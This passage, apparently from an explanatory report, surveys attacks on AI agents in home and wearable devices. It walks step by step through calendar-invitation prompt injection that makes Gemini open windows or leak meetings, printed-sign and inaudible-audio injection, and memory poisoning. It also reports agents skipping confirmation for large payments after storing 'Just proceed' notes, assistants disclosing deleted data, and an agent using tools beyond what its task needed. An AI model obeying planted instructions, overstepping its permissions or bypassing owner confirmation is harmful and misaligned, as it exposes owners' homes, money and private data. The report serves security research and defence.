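The owner's request and any outside material reach the model as one stream. Models that accept sound or images convert them into a similar internal form and process them alongside the words. The software can label who each part came from, but the labels are also part of the input. The model learns in training to heed them, but nothing guarantees that it will treat a stranger's email as information rather than instructions.

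*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) calls this weakness a fundamental property of large language models. The name "prompt injection" dates from September 2022 and comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by telling the database which part of a query is command and which is data, but language models have no equivalent way to separate the two. Unlike a database, a model may also follow a planted instruction on one occasion and ignore it on the next, so researchers report success rates.

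The harm a planted instruction can do depends on what the agent can access. Suppose the agent reads one in an email. If it has no tools and no private data, the worst it can do is give a wrong answer. If it has access to the owner's inbox, it might include something private in the answer, but only the owner would see it. If it can also open web pages, it can send the private text to a site the attacker controls. This kind of theft requires private data, outside content and tool access. A physical act requires only the last two, since an agent can unlock a door without knowing anything about the resident.

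### A calendar invitation that opens a window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated both kinds of attack on Google's Gemini assistants, using only their own accounts and surroundings. The attack that affected the home worked as follows.

1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation whose title contains instructions for the assistant. This takes nothing more than the victim's email address. Depending on the victim's settings, Google Calendar may add the event by itself.
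2. The victim later asks Gemini about upcoming events.
3. Gemini's calendar component fetches the events and passes their titles, including the planted one, to the central model that talks to the user.
4. The planted text tells the central model to do nothing for now and to wait for an ordinary word such as "thanks".
5. The victim thanks the assistant. The central model then calls the Google Home component, which opens the windows, starts the boiler or turns on the lights.

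The delay helps the attack get round the separation between Gemini's components. Only the central model could start another component, and each component kept its working material to itself, so the calendar component couldn't call the home component directly. It could still pass the titles to the central model as part of its normal function. When the victim said thanks, the central model was answering a new message from its owner, with the planted text still in the conversation. Brodt and colleagues point out that the delay also gets round a defence in which the agent fixes its plan before reading outside material and may not change it afterwards, because the harmful step comes in the next plan.

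Nassi and colleagues used variations on this method to delete calendar events, make an Android phone join a Zoom call and stream video, and send the titles of six meetings to an outside server. They count 14 attacks. For one, planting false information in long-term memory, they rely on another researcher's earlier demonstration. They also describe a self-spreading email worm that attackers could build from the other pieces. The paper shows that such attacks can work but does not report how often they succeed.

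Nassi and colleagues rated the attacks with a method adapted from a car-security standard. The method combines the most serious type of damage (to money, daily life, safety or privacy) with the average of six scores for how easy the attack is. They rated streaming video of the victim, opening the windows, stealing emails and the worm as critical. They rated stealing meeting details and phishing as very high, and four other attacks, including those involving the boiler and the lights, as high. In total, 10 of the 14 attacks (71%) were rated high or above, although the abstract gives 73%.

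By the paper's definitions, most of the attacks average about 2.5 out of 3 for ease, barely above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". Even if every attack dropped one grade in likelihood, the same ten would still rate high or above. The damage scores are easier to dispute, since turning on someone's lights gets the same overall rating as finding out where they are.

### Google's fixes, and the next invitation

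The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google added new protections before they published their findings. Gemini began asking for approval before more kinds of sensitive action, including controlling devices. Google also improved how it removes suspicious links and added a classifier that looks for planted instructions. The company says it reran the original attacks, with many variations, and that the defences held.

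Nassi and colleagues estimate that a set of five defences, which overlaps with Google's, would reduce every risk to medium or lower. They did not rerun the attacks to test this. The estimate assumes that an attacker would need doctoral-level knowledge of AI, a cluster of graphics processors, details of the defences and months of preparation. The ease score then falls to 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which an attack stops counting as "unlikely". If any of the six factors in the score were one point more favourable to the attacker, six of the attacks would be rated high again.

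An attack made public in January 2026 casts doubt on those assumptions. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that the security company Miggo hid instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. Gemini reads such descriptions when it answers routine questions about the owner's schedule. According to SecurityWeek, Gemini then wrote private meeting details into a new calendar event that the attacker could open. Each instruction looked like an ordinary user request, so a filter that searches for suspicious phrases had little to find.

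Android Authority reports that, according to Miggo's head of research, the attack got past Gemini's warnings despite the changes Google had made after the earlier work. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it. Miggo's staff are professionals and may well have needed weeks, but they carried out the attack with ordinary language, which makes it doubtful that attackers now need a computing cluster.

Brodt and colleagues argue that such attacks have come to resemble malware that works in steps, and they divide them into seven stages:

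- Initial access: the attacker gets text into the model's input.
- Privilege escalation: the text overcomes the model's training to refuse, which most people call jailbreaking.
- Reconnaissance: the model finds out what it can reach.
- Persistence: the instructions outlast the session, for instance in the agent's memory.
- Command and control: the attacker sends new orders.
- Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other apps, devices or people.
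- Action on objective: the agent does the damage.

Attackers can skip stages, and the window attack needs only a few. The attacker gains access through the invitation, the step from the calendar to Google Home is lateral movement, and opening the window is the action. The attack may not need jailbreaking, because the assistant already opens windows for its owner. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore gives little protection in a home, where most dangerous commands are also everyday ones.

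The seven stages come from a review of 36 studies and incidents, in which early attacks involved three stages and recent ones up to five. At least 21 attacks passed through four or more stages according to the abstract, but at least 15 according to the introduction. Nassi co-wrote both papers, so the second is not fully independent support for the first.

### Printed signs in front of the glasses

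An attacker can show instructions to smart glasses without needing an email address. For *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put printed instructions in real indoor settings and took more than 200 photographs of them with Meta smart glasses. They then gave the photographs to 12 vision-language models, along with questions a wearer might ask.

Three of the signs' six aims were to affect decisions, by making the model refuse to describe a scene, give the wrong exit direction, or say that a path with stairs was flat. The other three were to affect wording, by making the model use offensive language, describe a person unfavourably, or present an event in a bad light. The attacker in this study knows the type of place but not the question, so the team had a language model, GPT-5.2, write candidate texts of at most 15 words for each type of scene. They tested these on digital images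 and printed the ones that worked best.

The table shows attack success at four distances for seven of the 12 models, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | 1 m | 1.5 m | 2 m | 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.7% | 61.9% | 50.0% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 46.8% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 23.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 23.8% | 21.6% | 16.7% | 19.0% |
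| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.9% | 7.1% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The error rate of Qwen3-VL-235B, the most susceptible model, fell by more than half between 1 and 2.5 metres, while Gemini 3 Flash's hardly changed after the first half metre. At 2.5 metres, five of the 12 models had error rates below 5%. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the text becoming harder to see, so a larger sign would presumably work from further away, and 2.5 metres is not a safe distance. Dim light and a 45-degree angle made less difference, lowering Qwen3-VL-235B's rate by about 7 and 9 percentage points respectively.

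These are small samples. Most rates in the table are multiples of one in 42, which suggests that each is based on about 42 answers, so one answer changes a rate by more than two percentage points. The rise for Claude Sonnet 4 between 1 and 1.5 metres, for example, would be a difference of two answers.

The abstract gives the highest success rates as 96% for digital images and 60% in real surroundings, but the detailed results for real surroundings go up to 100%. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the figures probably average over different things. Qwen3-VL-235B reached 78.6% with the sign at the top right of the scene. In bright pictures from within 2 metres, it reached 100% on each of the refusal, exit-direction and stairs tasks. It did much worse on offensive language and slanted descriptions of events, which lowers any average over all six tasks. Its mean over the three distances up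 to 2 metres is 59.5%, which would fit the abstract's 60%.

A wearer would have struggled to notice these failures. In the exit test, an attack counted as successful only if the model gave the wrong direction without mentioning that it came from the sign. Li and colleagues also tried signs in Chinese and German, which many wearers couldn't read, and signs in fluorescent ink that shows only under ultraviolet light.

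The study tested only the models' answers, and none of the models could make tool calls. The team also sent the photographs to the 12 models separately, without using the assistant built into the glasses. Meta's assistant may have filters or weaknesses that these models lack, so the figures don't show how often a sign would mislead the assistant in Ray-Ban glasses. However, a wrong answer alone may harm a blind user who relies on it to take the next step on the stairs.

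If an attacker makes an agent such as VisionClaw misread something, the error could carry into a tool call, just as an accidental misreading can. The closest test of how such attacks affect an agent's actions used simulated kitchen robots. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) gave robots run by GPT-4o-mini chores such as putting food in the refrigerator, then added hostile text to the robots' description of their surroundings, as if a camera had read it off a notice.

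Nagaraja and colleagues planted text meant to make a robot break a mug and an egg, or put a knife in the microwave and close the door. The text induced harmful actions and made the robots finish fewer of their chores. The researchers inserted the text directly, so no camera could misread it, and they therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound. They ran each attack condition only five times.

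### A filter for signs

Telling a model to ignore all text in its surroundings would stop many of these attacks, but the glasses could then no longer read menus and street signs. Li and colleagues therefore built a filter that checks the text in a picture before the picture reaches the model. Software finds and reads the text, a small language model scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a planted instruction, and the filter blurs anything above 0.7. The filter should blur a notice that tells the assistant how to answer but leave an ordinary exit sign readable.

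The filter cut attack success against Qwen3-VL-235B from 100% to 15.3% on refusals and stairs, and from 100% to 11.5% on exit directions. About one attack in seven still succeeded on the question of whether the way ahead is safe. Claude Sonnet 4 benefited less on that question, with attack success falling from 61.5% to 23%.

Li and colleagues say the filter has little effect on normal use, but they give no figure. They concede that too much blurring can remove useful information, which might include the sign a blind user asked about. The filter also adds text recognition and a second model to every request, so answers take longer. A second version of the defence works inside the model's image processing, so only someone with access to the model's internals can install it. The team tried it on two models and one task.

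None of these tests included an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows about the defence and tries to get round it. Such an attacker might target the scoring model, which is a language model that reads the attacker's text. The attacker could also use a sign that makes a false statement about the route but contains no instruction. The filter would then have little to detect, though the sign might mislead a sighted person just as well.

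### Sounds that people miss

Attacks by sound are older than language-model assistants. One of the best known, DolphinAttack, plays a command above the range of human hearing, at 20 kilohertz or more. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the signal as $x_{adv}(t) = [1 + m\,x_m(t)]\cos(2\pi f_c t)$, where $x_m$ is the spoken command, $f_c$ is the inaudible frequency that carries it, and $m$ sets how strongly the command changes the carrier.

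Real microphones distort sound slightly, so along with the ultrasound they record a faint copy of the signal multiplied by itself. Squaring the expression above gives $\frac{1}{2}[1 + m\,x_m(t)]^2$ plus a part at twice the carrier frequency, which the device filters out. The first part contains the term $m\,x_m(t)$, which is the command at its normal pitch. The device therefore records speech that nobody in the room could hear. A later attack, NUIT, used sound near the upper limit of human hearing.

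Liu, Li and colleagues tested whether an outsider can command current models by talking over the owner. The hostile command plays while the owner is making a request, when the device is already listening, so a wake word does not prevent the attack. The team disguised commands in ten ways, including ultrasound, distortion, unusual speed and foreign languages, and mixed them into recordings of ordinary requests. They played 2,160 attack recordings to 11 models with simulated tools and counted how often a model followed the attacker.

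On average, the attacks succeeded 49.4% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was the most susceptible, at 69.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the least, at 27%. But without an attack, Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of requests correctly, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so it probably resisted some attacks only because it misheard them. In the sign study, the largest Qwen model was also the easiest of the Qwen models to fool. Claude Sonnet 4's low attack success rates in that study suggest that capable models aren't always easy to fool.

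Among the disguises, ultrasound worked in 81.6% of cases and foreign languages in 72.4%, but whispering worked in only 5.8%. The models completed 76% of owners' requests normally but only 25% under attack, so an owner would often notice that something had gone wrong, but might not know what.

These figures come from recordings mixed by software, with another language model helping to judge success. Liu, Li and colleagues caution that a simulated tool call doesn't prove a real product would do the same. In smaller tests with real loudspeakers, the inaudible attacks weakened faster with distance than disguises such as foreign speech. Some of those disguises still worked from 2 to 5 metres away. The team also got selected attacks to work on a commercial product, the Doubao AI Smartphone.

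An attacker can also alter a recording, such as a meeting or a song, before a user asks an assistant to summarise or identify it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, used a computer to adjust recordings until they pushed a model towards a chosen response, and made the changes sound like the natural echo of a room. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% across 13 models, even though the attacker didn't know what the user would ask.

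The attack also worked on commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft, which ran searches, downloaded files and emailed user information without permission. The attacker needs the internals of the target model or of a closely related model that its maker has published. Most pranksters therefore could not carry out the attack, but a skilled attacker could if the product uses a model from a family with openly published models. Chen and colleagues reported the flaws to both companies. For a pendant that listens to meetings, the most relevant case in the paper is an online meeting, where any participant can supply the altered sound.

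### Checking who is speaking

Liu, Li and colleagues also built a defence against overlapping speech. It splits the recording into separate voices and transcribes the second one. If the second voice belongs to a different person and contains a command, the defence blocks the request. The table gives the average success of five of the ten disguises before and after the defence was added.

| Disguise | Without the defence | With the defence |
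|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound (DolphinAttack) | 81.6% | 34.0% |
| Short pulses | 75.5% | 25.1% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| High frequency | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Changed speed | 42.3% | 20.4% |

The protection wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests on a bus, by a busy road or in a park. It blocked 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room with several people talking. A kitchen at dinner time may be closer to the meeting room than to the park, so a family could have about a third of its harmless requests blocked and switch the protection off.

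Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that the device could ask the owner to confirm that the command was theirs instead of blocking it, but they consider the extra question a drawback. The figures above cover the ten disguises the team had already built. An attacker who knew about the defence could replay or clone the owner's voice, and the team says the method is less reliable against both.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

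Filters and voice checks work only if they recognise an attack. Other defences are meant to stop the agent from acting on the attacks those miss.

One approach is to keep trusted instructions separate from outside data. Nassi and colleagues propose that once an assistant has read an email or invitation, it should not start another component without the owner's approval. They also suggest running each request twice, with and without the outside material, and checking with the owner when the resulting actions differ. Either rule would have interrupted the window attack if it still applied when the victim said "thanks" a moment later.

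But owners often want outside material to affect what the agent does, as when someone says "book a taxi to the address in the invitation". Both rules would interrupt this request as they would an attack, and running everything twice takes more computing and adds delay. Nassi and colleagues estimated the benefit of these rules but didn't measure it. Nagaraja and colleagues did measure the effect of a related form of separation in the robot kitchen. Giving each robot its own call to the model, instead of one call for all of them, made the attacks less successful but didn't end them.

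Narrow permissions work even if the model can't tell instructions from data. If an agent has no access to the windows, no invitation can make it open them. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) reports a small experiment on an agent using GPT-5.1, with office-style tools rather than a wearable. With no defences in place, the agent followed instructions planted in files in nine of ten runs. On another task, it used a powerful command tool in four of ten runs, though reading and writing files would have been enough. An agent with broad access may therefore use it even when nobody is attacking.

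These restrictions limit what the device can do. An assistant that can read the calendar but can't control the heating won't warm the house before its owner gets back from a trip. A maker can restore some functions by dividing permissions more finely, for example by letting the agent control lights but not windows, or lock a door but not unlock it. Someone has to write and maintain those rules, and Goel warns that mistakes in them can open new gaps or break useful functions. An adaptive attacker would also look for ways to do harm with the actions the rules still allow. In Miggo's attack, Gemini leaked private details by creating a calendar event, a very ordinary permission for an assistant.

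That leaves the confirmation step, which Google extended after the 2025 attacks. It can stop an attack that has worked on the model, as long as ordinary software enforces it and the model can't skip it. Goel rates human approval as the strongest protection for sensitive operations, but says it also causes the most delay and most limits the agent's independence. Goel also notes that people tire of approving requests. Spoken approval has the weaknesses described earlier, and an attacker who can inject sound might also supply the "yes".

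Nassi and colleagues suggest a countdown with a cancel button as a last resort. They leave it out of their estimate of the remaining risk because it leaves the user responsible for stopping the attack. On a bracelet or speaker without a screen, the user may not see the button.

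## What can go wrong with what the device remembers?

A misheard remark usually causes at most one mistake. But if the device stores the remark in persistent memory, an agent can act on it weeks later, when nobody remembers the conversation.

Listening devices collect a lot of such material. In his talk *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence for an Always-On Personal Agent* (2026), Steve Korshakov, an engineer at Bee, estimates that one wearer produces about ten million tokens (the word fragments that AI models process) a year, or roughly 20,000 English words a day. He adds that wearers usually say something extremely sensitive to friends or family within the first week. The device picks up much of this without anyone deciding to share it, because it keeps listening once it is on.

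### From a remark to a stored fact

Suppose the owner of a listening device says at dinner, "I might leave in March if the loan comes through." The device's handling of this remark can go wrong at seven stages.

1. Capture: the microphone picks up the sentence, perhaps without its beginning or mixed with a voice from the television.
2. Transcription: software turns the sound into text and may drop the word "might".
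3. Selection: a model decides that the remark is worth keeping, without asking the owner.
4. Storage: the model writes a short note, "Plans to leave job in March". The condition about the loan is gone, and "job" is a guess, since the owner may have meant the flat.
5. Retrieval: in February the owner asks the agent to email a manager about the summer rota. The software searches the memory for anything about work and finds the note.
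6. Use: the agent tells the manager that the owner will have left by summer.
7. Deletion: the owner removes the note, but a weekly summary may still contain it, and the manager still has the email.

Researchers have seen several of these failures in tests. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that had handled two emails about severance pay, £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. Its memory condensed the two amounts into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which neither email supported. In another case, the assistant took an old postcode from memory even though the current email thread contained the correction.

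Retrieval also brings in facts that are correct but irrelevant to the task. In *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when models should disregard what they remember, most models let irrelevant memories affect their answers more than 40% of the time. The test uses deliberately difficult cases, so the everyday rate is probably lower. Larger models and models that reason before answering did not reliably do better.

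### An audit of five commercial assistants

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on commercial products. It audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in about 3,800 sessions during June and July 2026, using free accounts on the web.

The team invented two people and gave each 83 personal facts, from diet and income to illnesses and criminal records. They made the values unusual, so a correct answer from an assistant probably came from memory. They fed the facts to the assistants in two ways. In ordinary chats, the invented user mentioned them while asking for help with something else and never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the other chats, the user pasted in a text, such as an email, that contained the facts along with phrases like "remember this", and asked for a summary or a rewrite.

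Afterwards the researchers checked each product's list of saved memories, asked the assistant what it remembered, and asked about each fact separately. They also tried to draw facts out indirectly, for example by setting a task that needed them or claiming to be in a hurry. They repeated the questions after deleting the chats, and again after also deleting the saved memories.

The table gives the main results. The first three columns of figures are shares of the 83 facts after the team deleted the chats but kept the saved memories. The last column is the share of answers that disclosed the requested fact after the team had deleted everything it could, averaged over both ways of supplying the facts and both kinds of question. The two stored figures for Replika are calculated from the published averages.

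| Assistant | Stored from ordinary chats | Of all 83, shown on the memory page | Stored from text with memory cues | Disclosed after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 84.3% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 59.0% | 38.6% | 47.0% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 65.1% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 44.6% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 47.0% | 2.1% |

Jarin and colleagues summarise the second column by saying that visible memory revealed about 20% less than the assistants had stored, meaning about 20 percentage points of the 83 facts. That figure compares the memory page with the answers to separate questions. The gap is wider when the page is compared with everything the team found. On average, the memory pages showed 21% of the facts and the assistants had stored 49%, so an owner who read the page would have seen less than half of what was stored. The assistants differed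 a lot, and Claude's page showed most of what it had stored.

Asking the assistants what they remembered worked no better. Claude listed 5 facts when the team asked, though it had stored 26. Copilot answered that it did not have the user's date of birth when asked directly, then gave it in response to an indirect prompt.

### What survived deletion

All five assistants disclosed some deleted information, even though the researchers waited 48 hours after deletion before checking. This information included illnesses, drug use and self-harm.

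When the facts came from ordinary chats, ChatGPT answered 35.0% of the separate questions correctly before its saved memories were deleted and 26.7% afterwards. Copilot's rate went from 24.8% to 23.8%, so pressing the button made almost no difference. Claude's rate fell from 10.1% to 0.6%, which suggests that companies can build deletion that mostly works.

Some of these figures are hard to explain, though. Copilot disclosed 23.8% after deletion when the facts came from ordinary chats but only 1.9% when they came from pasted text. With two invented people, a temporary fault at one company could change a result substantially. The team also describes no control account that had never received the facts, so guessing might explain a few correct answers about diet or country, though probably not an answer like ulcerative colitis.

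Gemini's result may have to do with timing. The option to delete all its memories was unavailable, so the team could only delete the chats, as it had done for the earlier test. Yet correct answers to separate questions fell from 10.3% to zero. Google's systems may have needed time to remove the chats. If so, some of Gemini's apparent hidden memory was material already waiting to be deleted, and 48 hours may also have been too short for some of the others.

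### The word "remember"

Pasted text with memory cues raised storage by about 25 percentage points for Copilot, 15 for Claude and 10 for Gemini. ChatGPT, which had little room to rise, gained 4 points, while Replika's storage fell by about 12 points. Claude stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers, from ordinary chats, but it stored half of those in the pasted text.

The cause is similar to that of prompt injection, because the assistant mistakes a phrase in somebody's email for an instruction from its owner. The cue words may not explain the whole increase, since the pasted text also presented the facts in one block rather than over a dozen messages. The finding still matters for devices that listen to a room, where people often tell each other to remember things. No one has tested whether a bracelet would treat "remember, I'm seeing the surgeon on Tuesday" as a command.

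### Memories that left in an email

The last part of the audit covered only Gemini, because the other assistants did not send emails by themselves in the tests. The team used the account with the pasted texts and prompted Gemini to write to an outside address. An email counted as a disclosure if it contained a fact that did not appear in the current conversation.

Gemini disclosed the fact in question 31.9% of the time, and it disclosed 59 of the 83 facts at least once. These included a home address, heavy drinking and emergency surgery after a miscarriage. It disclosed identifiers only 10% of the time, so it apparently protected passport numbers better than medical history. The prompts were designed to elicit memories, so the rate for ordinary emails would presumably be lower.

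Jarin and colleagues did not audit any wearables or household devices. Gemini for Home runs on Google's Gemini models, but the speaker may store and delete memories differently from the Gemini website. Amazon's Bee and Alexa+ are separate systems. The audit's percentages therefore may not apply to any of these products. But the audit shows that large companies have released memory pages that omit much of what the assistant has stored and delete buttons that don't erase all of it. Until someone tests a given device, its owner has little reason to trust either feature.

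### Planted memories

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes memory with two formulas that help to explain why an outsider who plants an entry needs only one chance:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory after session $t$, $\tau_t$ is the record of that session, and $U$ is whatever process updates the memory. When the user makes a new request $x_t$, the search $\rho$ selects the stored material $c_t$ that the model will see. If an attacker alters one web page or email that the agent reads in session 1, the change becomes part of $\tau_1$ and can enter $M_1$. It can then turn up in any later session without the attacker doing anything more.

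For example, a calendar invitation might lead a household agent to store the sentence "The cleaner may come in at any time." A month later, a stranger at the door says he is the cleaner. The invitation is gone by then, so the stored sentence looks like something the owner said.

Getting an assistant to store a false entry seems easy. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents, web pages and code repositories to make assistants store invented facts about their users. This worked in up to 99.8% of attempts with GPT-5.5 and up to 95% with Kimi K2.6. For the entry to do harm, the assistant must also retrieve it at a suitable moment and act on it.

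*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that store and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning. This is a concern for products that advertise how much they remember. Work on defences is at an early stage. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) found no earlier study that had proposed a defence for advanced agents against poisoning through web pages and other tool results, or measured how much such a defence would reduce an agent's usefulness. In a robot or an appliance, poisoned memory can have physical effects, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated unsafe behaviour as the main danger.

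### Harmless memories that make an agent careless

Memory can also make an agent less cautious, even when nobody attacks the memory and every stored entry is true. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave AI models minor programming chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the simulated user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The model finished the chore and wrote a note for its future use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user didn't want to confirm actions such as deletions, and ended it with "Just proceed."

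The researchers then started new sessions with the note loaded and gave the models simulated high-stakes tasks, such as a $1.2 million payment run to an account nobody had verified. In 200 of the scenarios, the right step was to ask the user first. Without a note, the models skipped this step less than 1% of the time. With the note, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 79% of everyday tasks and 81% of coding tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped it in 58% and 49%. The notes also led both models to skip safety checks that they could have run without bothering the user.

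Problems arise when a note applies to more situations than the user's original instruction did. For example, "Don't ask before deleting this file" becomes "don't ask". A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instruction. Better notes would only partly solve the problem. When Liang and colleagues loaded the full transcript of the chore instead of the note, the two models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases.

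Emotional conversations had a similar effect. When a user had earlier asked for kindness after a painful event, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of errors in that user's mathematical solutions, up from 22%. A device that hears its owner on bad days would collect many such memories.

The scenarios were simulated and designed to bring out the fault, and nearly all the models came from one company. The software also loaded the note into every session, whereas a product with thousands of memories might not retrieve it. Even so, an owner who tells a speaker to stop asking before it adds milk to the shopping list could weaken the confirmation step for a much larger purchase. This would not happen if ordinary software enforced that step.

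Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured how an agent's behavior changes as unrelated memories accumulate. They saved copies of the agent's memory at different lengths, then ran the same requests with each copy and with no memory. They counted a violation only if it occurred with the memory but not without it, and could be traced to something the agent had retrieved. The runs without memory matter because, in a stream of real emails from the company Enron, violations increased even for an agent without memory as the emails became more sensitive.

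In tests set in two fictional offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, memory systems that searched far back produced violations in about 30% to 50% of requests once their memories had grown long. The researchers had chosen requests that caused problems in a pilot run, so ordinary requests would fail less often, though the trend was the same.

The team also tested OpenClaw, the agent that VisionClaw uses to act. They filled its memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine programming work, then gave it tasks during which it might expose a password. Exposure rose with memory length for every combination of model and platform tested, and no agent flagged the problem. By Korshakov's estimate, a Bee wearer speaks more than 20,000 tokens' worth of words in a day, though the stored version is much shorter.

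### Seventeen errors or 438

A simple calculation shows how errors accumulate. If a device stores $f$ facts a day, a share $p$ of them is wrong, and it keeps them for $d$ days, the memory holds on average

$$E = f \times p \times d$$

wrong facts. Take 40 facts a day, of which 3% are wrong. A 14-day memory then contains 560 facts, about 17 of them wrong. After a year without deletion it contains 14,600 facts, 438 of them wrong. Both inputs are assumptions for illustration, since no maker publishes an error rate. At the same rate, the 477 facts that Leo Laporte's Bee had collected would include about 14 errors.

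The share of wrong facts is 3% whether the memory goes back two weeks or a year, so deleting old memories does not make the remaining ones more accurate. If the agent retrieves ten facts at random for a request, the chance that at least one is wrong is $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or 26%, in both cases.

Age makes a bigger difference, because facts that were right when the device stored them go out of date. People change jobs, medicines and partners. If 1% of the correct facts became outdated each week, the 14-day memory would contain about 5 outdated facts in addition to its 17 errors. The one-year memory would contain about 3,100 outdated facts, and roughly a quarter of everything in it would be wrong.

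### Keeping memories for a shorter time

Short retention therefore reduces outdated facts the most. It also leaves fewer old entries that an unrelated request could bring up. In tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, violation rates stayed level at about 10% to 20% when memory was limited to recent material, however long the agent had been running.

Deleting everything after two weeks makes a device less useful, since it can't remind its owner of a birthday mentioned months earlier. A maker could set different periods for different kinds of information, keeping a record of an allergy until the owner removes it but a remark about someone's mood for only a day.

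Even a short retention period leaves recent entries in place, and in the experiments by Liang and colleagues, one session was enough to produce the careless behaviour. Information can also stay in memory past its deletion deadline. If the agent retrieves a false fact on day 13 and repeats it in a new summary, the fact is kept for another 14 days. Deadlines also work only if entries are actually deleted, which the audit gives reason to doubt.

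### Recording where each memory came from

A device could store the source of every fact, including who said it, when, and whether it came from speech, an email or the model's own guess. The owner could then remove everything from a suspicious email in one step. Software could also prevent the device from unlocking a door based on a fact from a stranger's message.

It is hard to keep each memory linked to its source, though. The promise of £20,000 came from a summary that wrongly combined two genuine emails. A listening device also has to identify who was speaking, and it often gets this wrong. Even when Liang and colleagues tested models on complete transcripts of the original occasion, the models applied them too widely.

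Al-Tawaha and colleagues tried a related check during retrieval. Their monitor compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved memories and flags a mismatch before the model answers. It caught 97% of the violations in the medical practice and 98% of those at the registrar's office. Judging from the published scores, about half of its warnings were false alarms. That may be tolerable if a warning only makes the agent answer without the memory, but less so if every warning interrupts the owner.

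### Asking the owner to check

Checking 40 new facts a day at ten seconds each takes about seven minutes, and few owners will keep that up. If they found half the errors, 219 would remain after a year. They would also have to check the facts from memory, since Bee keeps no audio.

Review is also limited because the memory page may be incomplete, as it was for most of the assistants in the audit, and because the wording of an entry is a poor guide to what an agent will do with it. In the study by Liang and colleagues, notes that seemed broader did not consistently lead to more unsafe actions.

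Asking the owner about a memory would probably work better when the agent is about to use it for something important. In the dinner example, the agent could ask, "Should I tell your manager you're leaving in March? I have that from a conversation on 3 February." The owner then has one fact to check and a reason to care about it. This works only if the device has kept the source of the memory.

### Confidential computing at Amazon and Apple

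Confidential computing deals with who else can read an agent's memories, whereas the remedies so far deal with what the agent does with them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes confidential computing as including isolated hardware and attestation, which is a cryptographic proof of which software a server is running.

Amazon claims that Bee Private Compute processes conversations where no one, including Amazon, can access them. Korshakov explains that the owner's phone creates the encryption key. Before sending it to the server, the phone checks the server's attestation and looks for its software in a public log. The server then copies the key to selected other machines in the protected environment. The models run there too, so no outside AI company receives the conversations. The servers hold the key only in working memory and must discard it after seven days, a period Bee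 chose so that the agent could keep working if the owner didn't open the phone for a while.

Amazon also writes that only the owner's device creates and controls the keys. This overstates the device's control, because Amazon's servers hold a working copy of the key for up to a week. Only the phone stores the key permanently. This still protects the owner, because nobody can read the stored transcripts without the key. If the owner destroyed the key, the transcripts should become unreadable once the servers' copies of it had expired, even if Amazon never erased the transcripts.

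Outsiders can verify part of this. Korshakov says that anyone can look up the software in the public log, and that a separate group at Amazon controls the log, so Bee's team can't release a change unnoticed. A log entry identifies the software but doesn't prove that it is free of faults or does only what Amazon describes. BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* reports that Bee has said third parties can audit its design. According to Korshakov, auditors do examine it, but Bee doesn't publish the full audit material and, at the time of his talk, hadn't yet published the attestation details.

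Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, uses the same basic check. *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, stresses that the user's device decides whether a server is acceptable, so the user need not take Apple's word for it. The post treats outside security reviews as evidence that the design is serious, and acknowledges that researchers have attacked confidential computing. Apple says that its servers keep no personal data after answering a request and that it publishes their software for researchers to inspect. If so, outsiders can check more of Apple's system than of Bee's. Apple's servers also do a simpler task, since Bee's agent is meant to remember things and work for days.

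### What encryption leaves open

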